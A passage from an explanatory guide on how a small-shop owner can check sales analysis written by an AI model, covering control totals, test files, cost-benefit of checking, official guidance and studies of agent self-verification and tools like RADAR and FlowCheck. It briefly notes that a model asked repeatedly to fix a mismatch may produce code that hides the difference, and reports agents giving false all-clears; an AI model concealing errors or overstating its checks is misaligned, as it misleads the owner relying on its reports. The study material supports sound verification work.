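The owner can filter the original orders file for customer 0104, see a single order for 500, and ask, "What total do you have for customer 0104, and which rows make it up?" The faulty merge gives 1,000, from two identical rows. The owner can also work out one average by hand. North has two customers who spent 300 each, so the average must be 300, but the report gives 200. Together, the two checks take about five minutes.

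The owner should check customers whose totals are likely to be wrong, such as the biggest buyer, someone with a refund, or anyone on the list of repeated numbers. Random checks can easily miss errors. The merge gave four of the six customers the right total, so checking one at random would reveal an error only one time in three. In a large file where 1% of customers have a wrong total, checking ten at random would find one only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

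### Changing one input

Even when the owner doesn't know the right answer, they can often predict how it should change when the input changes. In what software testers call metamorphic testing, the tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. *From Untestable to Testable (2026)* traces the method to a 1998 proposal by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu.

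The owner could change customer 0104's order from 500 to 600 in a copy of the file, upload it, and ask the AI to run exactly the same code on it and show both sets of results. South's sales should rise by 100, but they would rise by 200. Changing customer 0106's order would not affect the report. Each test takes about five minutes.

Some changes to the data don't expose the error. Doubling every amount doubles every total in the faulty report, just as it would in a correct one. Raising customer 0102's order by 100 raises North's total by 100, as it should. The change has to affect a row that the code may have mishandled, so the list of repeated and missing customers is a good place to start.

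### A tiny file with a known answer

The shop's files are small enough to check by hand, but most aren't. An owner with 10,000 orders can make two tiny files that contain the same kinds of trouble and run the code on those. These would do:

| Customer | Orders | Entry in the customers file |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | North |
| B | 10 | South, listed twice |
| C | 100 | No region |
| D | 1,000 | Missing |

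The correct result is 3 for North, 10 for South and 1,100 without a region, for a total of 1,113. Each digit of the total comes from one customer, so mistakes are easy to trace. The code behind the faulty report would give 3 for North and 20 for South, for a total of 23. The 2 in the tens place means the code counted B twice, and the missing hundreds and thousands mean it lost C and D. The code would also give North an average of 1.5 per customer, although A is its only customer and spent 3.

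The files take about 15 minutes to make, and the owner can reuse them. The request could be, "Run exactly the same code on these two test files, changing only the file names, and show me what it prints." The owner should leave out the expected answer here too.

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that supports this check. Eleven people who could not program chose between database queries without reading them. For each of 240 questions, participants saw a very small database and the results that different queries gave on it, and picked the result that answered the question. The queries selected this way were right 75% of the time, as were the database experts' original answers. Codex, the OpenAI model that wrote the queries, was right 59% of the time on its own.

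One faulty query was meant to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog, but it returned every first name that appeared among both cat owners and dog owners. Zhong and colleagues point out that even experts would find this mistake hard to see in the code. But it is obvious in a database where Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, because the query returns "Alice" although no student has both pets.

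The shop's owner would have a harder job than the participants, because software searched for databases on which the competing queries disagreed, while the owner has to think up such cases alone. Panko and Ordway warn that people tend to choose test cases that confirm a program is right rather than ones likely to break it. A tiny file without a repeated customer would not have revealed the mistake that the shop's code makes with repeated customers.

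### Tracing every figure

To check the report's text last, the owner can ask: "For every number in the report, show me the printed output it came from, and mark any number that no code printed." Checking the list for a one-page report takes about ten minutes. Because the model also writes the list, the owner should check a few figures against the output itself, starting with any ratio or comparison in the opening paragraph.

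Tracing would have caught ChatGPT's report of 50 orders from a file of 40, but not the shop's error, because the code did print 1,400 for South.

### The shop's report under every check

| Check | Result | 0104's order doubled | 0106's order lost | 0105's order left out of regions | Average per row, not per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row count after the merge | 7 and 7 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
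| Control total after the merge | 2,600, not 2,800 | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Lists of repeated, missing and blank entries | 0104, 0106 and 0105 listed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Regions against the control total | 2,000, not 2,800 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Customer 0104 by hand | 1,000, not 500 | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| North's average by hand | 200, not 300 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
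| Customer 0104's order raised by 100 | South rises by 200 | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Tiny file | 23, not 1,113 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Figures traced to outputs | All match | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The two checks that compare totals show that something is wrong but not which order is involved. The tiny file does well partly because its four customers were designed around these four errors. It contains no customer number with a stray space, for example, so it would not reveal that kind of mismatch.

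### Errors that pass every check

None of these checks catches a wrong definition. If the owner wanted sales after refunds and the code added up sales before refunds, every total would still match and you could still trace every figure to an output. The only protection is to settle the definitions before the work starts.

Errors in the original file also pass these checks. Shi and colleagues altered a product ledger, and a control total from it would have been 1,176, the same unsupported sum that Claude Sonnet 5 reported. The list of repeated entries would have shown the two conflicting rows, but only someone who knew the products could have said which was right.

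Control totals also miss errors that move money from one group to another. If the code put customer 0103 in North instead of South, the shop's total would stay the same. The owner would find the mistake only by checking that customer or by knowing where the customer lives.

Searches are harder to check than sums because a list of search results has no control total. When Muse Spark missed three tenancies in a property workbook, the owner had no expected number to compare with the six on its list. One remedy is to ask for the rejected items too, with a reason for each, so that the two lists together must include every tenancy. This fails if the code never opened the sheet that contains the missing items.

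Most of these checks are based on accounting and data-engineering practice. The closest measurements of how well they work come from software that makes similar comparisons automatically. With Yan and colleagues' checking system, errors in combining or reshaping data fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, while errors in choosing the data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. The system also searched the files more carefully, so checks don't account for the whole improvement. The pattern still fits the shop's results, where the checks are good at finding lost and repeated rows but poor at finding a wrong choice of data.

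An answer can pass a check and still be wrong. The system in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy (2026)* tests whether a query used the required filters and the right period, and whether its result is empty or contains impossible values. It rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed in one set of questions were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed in another.

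### How much checking a result deserves

All the checks together take about 50 minutes, which is too long for a figure that nobody will act on. A rough expected-loss calculation can help the owner decide. Let *p* be the chance that the report contains an error that would change a decision, *L* the cost of that wrong decision, *d* the share of such errors that checking catches, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if:

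*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that *p* is 10%, that the owner's checks catch half of the errors, and that 50 minutes of the owner's time is worth $30. Suppose also that a programmer who reads the code charges $300 and catches half of the remaining errors. These numbers are invented, but the first two are roughly in line with published results. DS-STAR got about 14% of the easy DABStep questions wrong, and participants in the experiment by Zhong and colleagues cut the share of wrong queries from 41% to 25%, a reduction of about two fifths.

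The table adds the cost of checking to the loss that the owner can still expect:

| Cost of a wrong decision | No checks | Owner's checks | Owner's checks and a programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $35 | $333 |
| $2,000 | $200 | $130 | $380 |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $2,530 | $1,580 |

With these numbers, the owner's checks are worth doing if a wrong decision would cost more than $600, and the programmer is worth paying for if it would cost more than $12,000. If the chance of an error were 2% instead of 10%, both thresholds would be five times as high.

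The calculation is least reliable for rare disasters. It treats a 1% chance of losing $100,000 as equal to a guaranteed loss of $1,000, but an owner whose shop would not survive a $100,000 loss should check more than the calculation suggests.

A file's size is a poor guide to how much checking it needs. Thorne and Collins found that the most damaging spreadsheet errors were often in fairly ordinary workbooks that people used for important decisions. In the 2024 UK general election, a spreadsheet fault led officials in Putney to announce a result that was missing 6,558 votes.

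### Official guidance

The UK government's main guide to checking analysis is *The AQuA Book (2025), by the Government Analysis Function*, which replaced the 2015 edition. It requires every analysis to have some checking, in proportion to its risk. Much like the formula, it defines risk by combining how likely an error is with how much harm it would do. It notes that an analyst can rarely change the harm, so checks have to make errors less likely. Someone who lacks the time for proper checks should put that in writing, along with the known limitations.

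The book's firmest rule is that the person who does an analysis can't also be its formal checker, however small the job. In the shop, the model does the analyst's work, so the owner can be the checker but the chat that produced the figures can't. The book also calls for competent reviewers, and an owner who can't read code meets that standard only for checks like those above.

The rules in the UK government's *Quality assurance maturity model* cover analysis done by or for the government, even if the person doing it is not a professional analyst. *Quality assuring analysis*, from the government's data community, covers spreadsheets and even calculations on the back of a napkin.

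A programmer can read the code a language model writes, and anyone can rerun it on the same files and expect the same answer. The model itself fits the description in *The AQuA Book*, which treats AI models as black boxes, systems whose inner workings people can't easily see, and advises relying more on experts to check their results.

US banking guidance has a narrower scope. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators describe as too new and fast-changing to include. A regional sales report written by an AI agent would be excluded both because its arithmetic is simple and because an agent wrote it,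 although the regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools.

Panko and Ordway found little official guidance on end-user computing, the software that staff build for themselves. COSO, the framework that most US companies were using to meet the financial reporting law of 2002, had only two brief paragraphs on the subject in its 1994 edition and did not mention spreadsheets. Panko and Ordway also report that the usual threshold for a serious misstatement in company accounts is an error of 5% in revenue. The shop's total after the merge is off by more than that, at 7% too low.

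### When to bring in a programmer

Two reasons to hire someone who reads code are the cost of an error and a mismatch that the owner can't explain. If the control total is still off by 200 after the model has tried twice to fix the merge, asking again may only produce code that hides the difference.

The owner should also get help with any analysis that nobody in the business could do by hand, such as a sales forecast or a test of whether an advertising campaign worked. A control total can show that all the orders went into the forecast, but not whether the forecasting method suits them.

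The programmer needs the original question, the files, and the code that produced the final figures. That code may differ from the first version if an agent repaired it. The programmer also needs to be told what the owner knows about the data, for instance that the second row for customer 0104 is a typing mistake.

Even a good reader will miss some errors. Panko and Ordway describe an experiment in which people working alone found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet, while groups of three found 83%. The owner's checks are therefore useful even when a programmer has approved the code, but they should come first, to avoid paying someone $300 to find that the regional figures don't add up.

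### Next month's files

Once the report is right, the owner will probably want to save the code and run it on the next set of files, but the checks showed only that it handled the old files correctly. If the shop's customers file had listed every customer once, with a region, the default inner merge would have produced correct sales totals for both regions and passed every comparison of totals. The same code would count an order twice if a later file listed its customer twice, and would drop an order if its customer was missing from the file.

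The model may have fixed a problem in a way that works only for the current data. If it removed only the second row for customer 0104, rather than all repeated customers, a repeat of 0103 next time would double that customer's orders. Code that adds up North and South by name would leave out a new region called West. If the dates April 1 to June 30 are written into the code, it may report the old quarter again or return nothing. England's Covid-19 reporting also worked until the files became too long for the template.

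Errors can also stay hidden for years. According to Thorne and Collins, an error remained in a design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh for eight years before anyone discovered its consequences, and the ventilation needed £16 million of repairs.

For repeated analyses, the Government Analysis Function advises focusing on which version of the code ran and which data and settings each run used. It also suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the data or the analysis without reviewing them first. The Federal Reserve recommends watching for changes in a bank's products, clients and data that could make an old model unsuitable.

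For the shop, this means repeating the control totals, the lists and the comparison of regions with the whole for every new set of files, which takes about 15 minutes. The tiny file needs another run only when the code changes. Panko and Ordway think tests with known answers are most useful after a code change, because any result that should have stayed the same but didn't points to a new error. An owner who asks a chatbot the same question each quarter, instead of running saved code, should assume the code has changed every time.

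The owner should also keep notes with the code on any oddities in the files and how to handle them. In 2026 the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, was about 37 meters too short because the spreadsheet of starting positions was wrong for that distance. Experienced staff had known to correct for this, but they had left.

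## Checks done by software or by another model

Repeating the same comparisons for every new set of files takes time, so the owner may want to automate some of the checking. The owner can ask a model to review the work, or use software that blocks the AI from taking certain steps. Other tools let the owner see what the AI did, or state what should happen, without reading or writing code.

### Asking a model to check its own work

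The easiest request is "check your work", and agents often do so without being asked. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well such checks work. They studied ten terminal agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, on 89 tasks with three attempts at each. They found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state on a fresh machine and ran the official test on it, so that they could compare the true result with what the agent's own check had found.

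| Question | Average of the ten agents |
|---|---|
| Did the agent check its complete solution? | 99.5% |
| If the solution was wrong, did the check expose an error? | 61.4% |
| If the check exposed a real error, did the agent repair it? | 49.4% |
| If the check exposed an error, was the solution really wrong? | 92.7% |
| If the check found no error, was the solution right? | 51.5% |

When an agent's own check finds a problem, the problem is nearly always real. An all-clear is much weaker evidence, and its value depends on how often first solutions are right. Let *a* be that share, *p* the share of right solutions that pass the check, and *d* the share of wrong solutions that the check exposes. The chance that a solution is right once it has passed is:

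*ap* ÷ (*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*))

For GPT-5.5, *a* was 49%, *p* was 92% and *d* was 50%, so an answer that passed the check had a 64% chance of being right. The shop's question is easier than these tasks. If the first answer were right 90% of the time and the check worked equally well, an all-clear would raise the owner's confidence only from 90% to 94%.

GPT-5.5's checks exposed 50% of its errors, compared with 70% for Qwen3.5-9B, a much weaker model. Weak models probably make cruder mistakes, which are easier to catch. But GPT-5.5 fixed 75% of the errors its checks exposed, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5-9B. Checking was still worthwhile, since 32% of first solutions and 57% of final ones were right across all ten agents.

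These were command-line tasks, and in some of them a wrong answer produces an error message. In one, the agent had to complete a mathematical proof, and the proof-checking program rejected its first attempt and identified the faulty line. A sales total of 2,600 produces no error message, even if it is wrong.

### Visible failures and plausible wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how much the objection matters. Six models worked through 24 tasks using tools, which are functions an agent can call to do things like look up a price or book a trip. In most runs, Kraishan's software introduced a fault into one call. Three kinds of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed input) produced an error message. The fourth returned a believable wrong result, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list with one item missing.

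Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message, but in only 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked. The shop's merged total is only 7% too low, which is a smaller error than in any of the altered numbers.

Kraishan then added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. The agent detected 59.6% of wrong values with this line and 60.6% without it. The line was tested on only two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, and all six models in the study are now old, so a better prompt or a newer model may do better. Model versions that reason at length before acting were no safer than their ordinary counterparts. They changed course more often after a fault,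 but noticed fewer faults and finished the task about equally often.

### Going back to the source data

A wrong intermediate result does little harm if the agent returns to the original file. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tests whether data agents do this, using a benchmark called ToxicBench. The benchmark software runs the agent's calculation correctly, then alters the result before the agent receives it, but leaves the source tables unchanged. For instance, an agent that is asked which store had the highest revenue gets the correct amount, $450,000, attached to the wrong store. Checking whether the amount looks reasonable would not catch this error, because only the original rows show which store the amount belongs to.

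Three kinds of agent using a GPT model succeeded 92% to 99% of the time on 118 tasks when the results were unaltered. Altering the results lowered their success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, even though the tables still contained the right answer.

Tao and Yin also compared several remedies, using Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Method | Tasks right despite an altered result |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
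| A second attempt that has not seen the first answer | 100% |
| A second attempt told to verify the first answer | 90% |
| The same, with a checklist of common errors | 97% |

A fresh start did at least as well as a request to verify, possibly because a model that has read the first answer tends to stay close to it. The scoring program may exaggerate the gap, since the plain request to verify scored as well as the fresh start when people graded 20 of the tasks by hand.

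The software altered only the first result, so the second attempt had correct calculations to work from, which the owner can't count on. Tao and Yin therefore ran a controlled test in which they chose the evidence for the second attempt. With correct evidence, 48 of 48 fresh starts and 47 of 48 reviews reached the right answer. When the later evidence had the same error as the first result, none did.

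The shop's faulty merge resembles the second case. A model that reviews the report by re-adding the merged table will get 1,400 for South every time, because the table contains customer 0104's order twice. The review has to start from the two original files. Asking the same question in a new chat, with the same files but without the first answer, is probably a better check than asking "are you sure?", which did not correct a false claim about shipping speed in a KDnuggets test.

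### Why two models can make the same mistake

A new chat, or even a model from another company, may repeat the error. Both models were trained on much of the same public code, where merges often have no stated type. Both also work only from a column called "customer", which looks as if it lists each customer once. If the code from both treats it that way, both results will be 1,400.

The best evidence on shared errors comes from exam-style questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, found that models often agree even when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so picking the two best models does not make their errors independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models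 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT and Claude models and found that they made some of the same confident errors. That result is based on about a dozen questions and could be due to chance.

A calculation shows how much this weakens a second opinion. Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. Assume instead that the second is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, so both fail on 10%, and that they then give the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Both are right on 70% of questions, and they share a wrong answer on 8.7%. When they agree, the answer is wrong with probability:

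8.7 ÷ (70 + 8.7) = 11%

With independent errors, the same calculation gives 5%. Agreement would still cut the 20% risk, but by half instead of three quarters.

None of these three papers tested analysis code. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, so models will give the same wrong answer more easily than they would in a spreadsheet with thousands of possible wrong totals. But in the financial modeling test described earlier, seven agents reported the same wrong figure, 933.6 million. Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. If two models report 1,400 and 900 for South, at least one is wrong or has read the question differently, and the owner knows to check that figure.

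### Fixed rules around the model

A fixed rule gives the same result every time and doesn't depend on a model to detect errors. Yan and colleagues built such rules into RADAR, a four-step checking system that they compared with DS-STAR.

1. **Inspecting the files.** Before the analysis starts, software lists the columns and sample values of each file, sheet by sheet, and records whether it read everything or only part. A language model then picks the files that seem relevant.
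2. **Recording each operation.** The agent submits its work as operations of eight kinds, such as loading a table, listing a column's values or running an SQL query. It has to name the tables that an operation uses. RADAR stores the columns and number of rows that come out.
3. **Rejecting some operations before they run.** If a query combines two tables of several rows without saying which rows match, RADAR refuses it and asks for a matching condition or a statement that the agent wants every combination. RADAR also refuses a filter for a value that it knows is absent. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", a query for "United States" comes back with the list of actual values.
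4. **Giving feedback on odd results.** If a merge or filter runs but returns no rows, RADAR looks up the keys and values involved and sends them to the agent. An empty result can be correct, so the agent decides what to do.

The filter rule applies only when RADAR has a complete list of the column's values. A value missing from a five-row preview may appear in a later row, so rejecting the query on that basis could block a correct query. RADAR also skips a check when it can't interpret the query's structure.

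In 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors and gave no answer in 24 tasks, compared with 405 and 84 for DS-STAR. The rules account for only part of the improvement. Silent errors rose to 377 when Yan and colleagues switched off the rejections, feedback and repairs, and to 409, slightly more than with DS-STAR, when they instead switched off the first look at the files.

RADAR also did worse than DS-STAR on the easy questions in DABStep, getting 80.6% right against 86.1%. The gap is only about four of the 72 questions, but the easy questions are the most like the shop's. On the hard questions, RADAR raised the score from 22.8% to 47.1%.

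The rules did little to prevent wrong data choices, which remained the most common error. A rule can check that no row contains "United States", but not whether the question was about the United States. Supplying the right files in advance didn't solve the problem either. It raised RADAR's score on KramaBench only from 0.723 to 0.747.

RADAR would probably not have stopped the shop's faulty merge. That merge uses the customer number as its key, and none of the rules Yan and colleagues describe rejects a merge with a key for dropping or repeating rows. RADAR would record seven rows going in and seven coming out. A programmer could add a stricter rule, for example that attaching regions must leave the number of orders and their sum unchanged. That rule couldn't apply to every merge, because the clothing shop that pairs each size with each color needs the extra rows.

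### Tools for seeing the work or stating what should happen

Co-audit tools, such as Pista, the Excel add-in that pauses after each step, help a person check what an AI has produced. Other tools inspect a finished spreadsheet. *Kale* mentions PerfectXL, which maps how cells depend on each other, and ExceLint, which uses the rectangular layout of a sheet to find suspicious formulas. Such a map can show the spreadsheet's owner that a total doesn't include the March sheet. But Aurigemma and Panko found that tools that look for odd patterns miss most wrongly planned calculations.

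#### FlowCheck

FlowCheck, which Vir and colleagues built for web apps, checks the code against what the user expects. The user clicks on a button and then on whatever it should change, which fills in the sentence "When I take [action], these update: [component]". For the discount that never reached the total, the user would click "Apply" and then the total. FlowCheck turns this into a formal condition and searches the code for any path on which the button fails to update the total. It does this without running the app, so the same code always gets the same verdict.

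Vir and colleagues wrote 14 to 21 such conditions for each of four apps and had an agent plant 30 faults that broke them. FlowCheck caught all 30 without a false alarm. Three language models also reviewed the code, with prompts of increasing detail, and caught 26 faults at best. With the most detailed prompt, models sometimes found a fault and then dismissed it. For example, one found that an update was missing for a certain type of customer but concluded that the code was never meant to run.

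The perfect score is little evidence that FlowCheck would catch faults that nobody thought to write a condition for. Vir and colleagues had earlier found 23 faults in AI-built apps by hand, and FlowCheck's conditions could fully express only 11 of them. FlowCheck also mostly checks which inputs a number comes from, not how the code combines them. A version for data analysis could therefore confirm that South's total depends on both of the shop's files and still accept the wrong total of 1,400. Vir and colleagues haven't yet tested FlowCheck with its intended users.

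#### Kale

Kale prevents one kind of spreadsheet mistake because its formulas can refer to a single cell, a whole row or a whole column, but not to a range such as B2 to B8. If someone adds an order in row 9, an ordinary spreadsheet's total over B2 to B8 may leave it out, while a Kale total covers the whole column and includes it. Reinhart and Rogoff's average left out data because its range was too short, a mistake that Kale's formulas don't allow.

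In the user study, 12 people worked in Google Sheets and 13 in Kale. The tasks contained seven traps, and in four of them Kale eliminated errors that at least half of the Sheets users made. It didn't help when a new column belonged in an average over part of a row. Eleven of the 13 Kale users left the column out, as did 10 of the 12 Sheets users. Two Kale users made a new mistake because Kale kept formulas attached to rows they had moved on purpose.

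Overall, Kale's users did not get significantly more formulas right. The study barred participants from using AI tools, so it doesn't show whether a model would write better formulas in Kale.

#### Static analysis of formulas

Static analysis examines code or formulas without running them. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (Cheng, 2026) describes a version that replaces each value with its type, such as text, date or number. The software can then flag a formula that adds the text "abc" to a cell that may hold a number, whatever that number is. In the shop, this would catch an amount typed as "700 USD" in a column of numbers, but not a formula that adds up the wrong column of numbers.

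Cheng, whose company sells spreadsheet tools, tested software that gives GPT-4.1 a summary of each sheet, with the type and formula of every large block of cells, before the model answers a question. In 22 of the 50 test cases, a simpler method without the summary had failed at least one of three runs. With the summary, the model got all three runs right in 16 of those 22. Because these were the cases where the simpler method did badly, some improvement was likely even if the summary did not help. Cheng also proposes running AI-written formulas through static analysis before the user sees them, but did not test this.

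### Errors that only the owner can settle

The table applies these checks to mistakes that could occur in the shop's report. The verdicts are inferred from how the tools work, because nobody has tested all the tools on the same files.

| Mistake | A model reviewing from the original files | A fixed rule | What the owner has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter for "north" when the file has "North" | Likely to catch it | Catches it | Nothing |
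| An amount typed as text | May catch it | Catches it | Nothing |
| Customer 0104's order counted twice | May repeat the mistake | Catches it if someone wrote the rule | That each customer should appear once |
| Customer 0106's order lost | May repeat the mistake | Catches it if someone wrote the rule | That every order should count |
| Average per order, not per customer | Catches it if the request was clear | Misses it | Which average the question meant |
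| Refunds included | Misses it if the request left them out | Misses it | Whether sales means before or after refunds |
| Two regions on file for one customer | May point it out | Can point it out | Which region is right |

A machine can find the first two mistakes without human help because they contradict the data. In the next two, the data is consistent with more than one intention, so a rule helps only after someone has said which intention applies. The rest depend on facts about the business that may not be in either file.

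The owner needs to supply most of these facts only once. "Every order counts exactly once" and "sales means after refunds" can go into the request each quarter. A programmer could turn the first into a check that stops the program if any order is missed or counted twice. Checking the second requires a column that marks refunds, or a separate total from the till to compare with. When a customer has two regions, though, the owner has to choose the right one each time, and software can only prompt for that choice.
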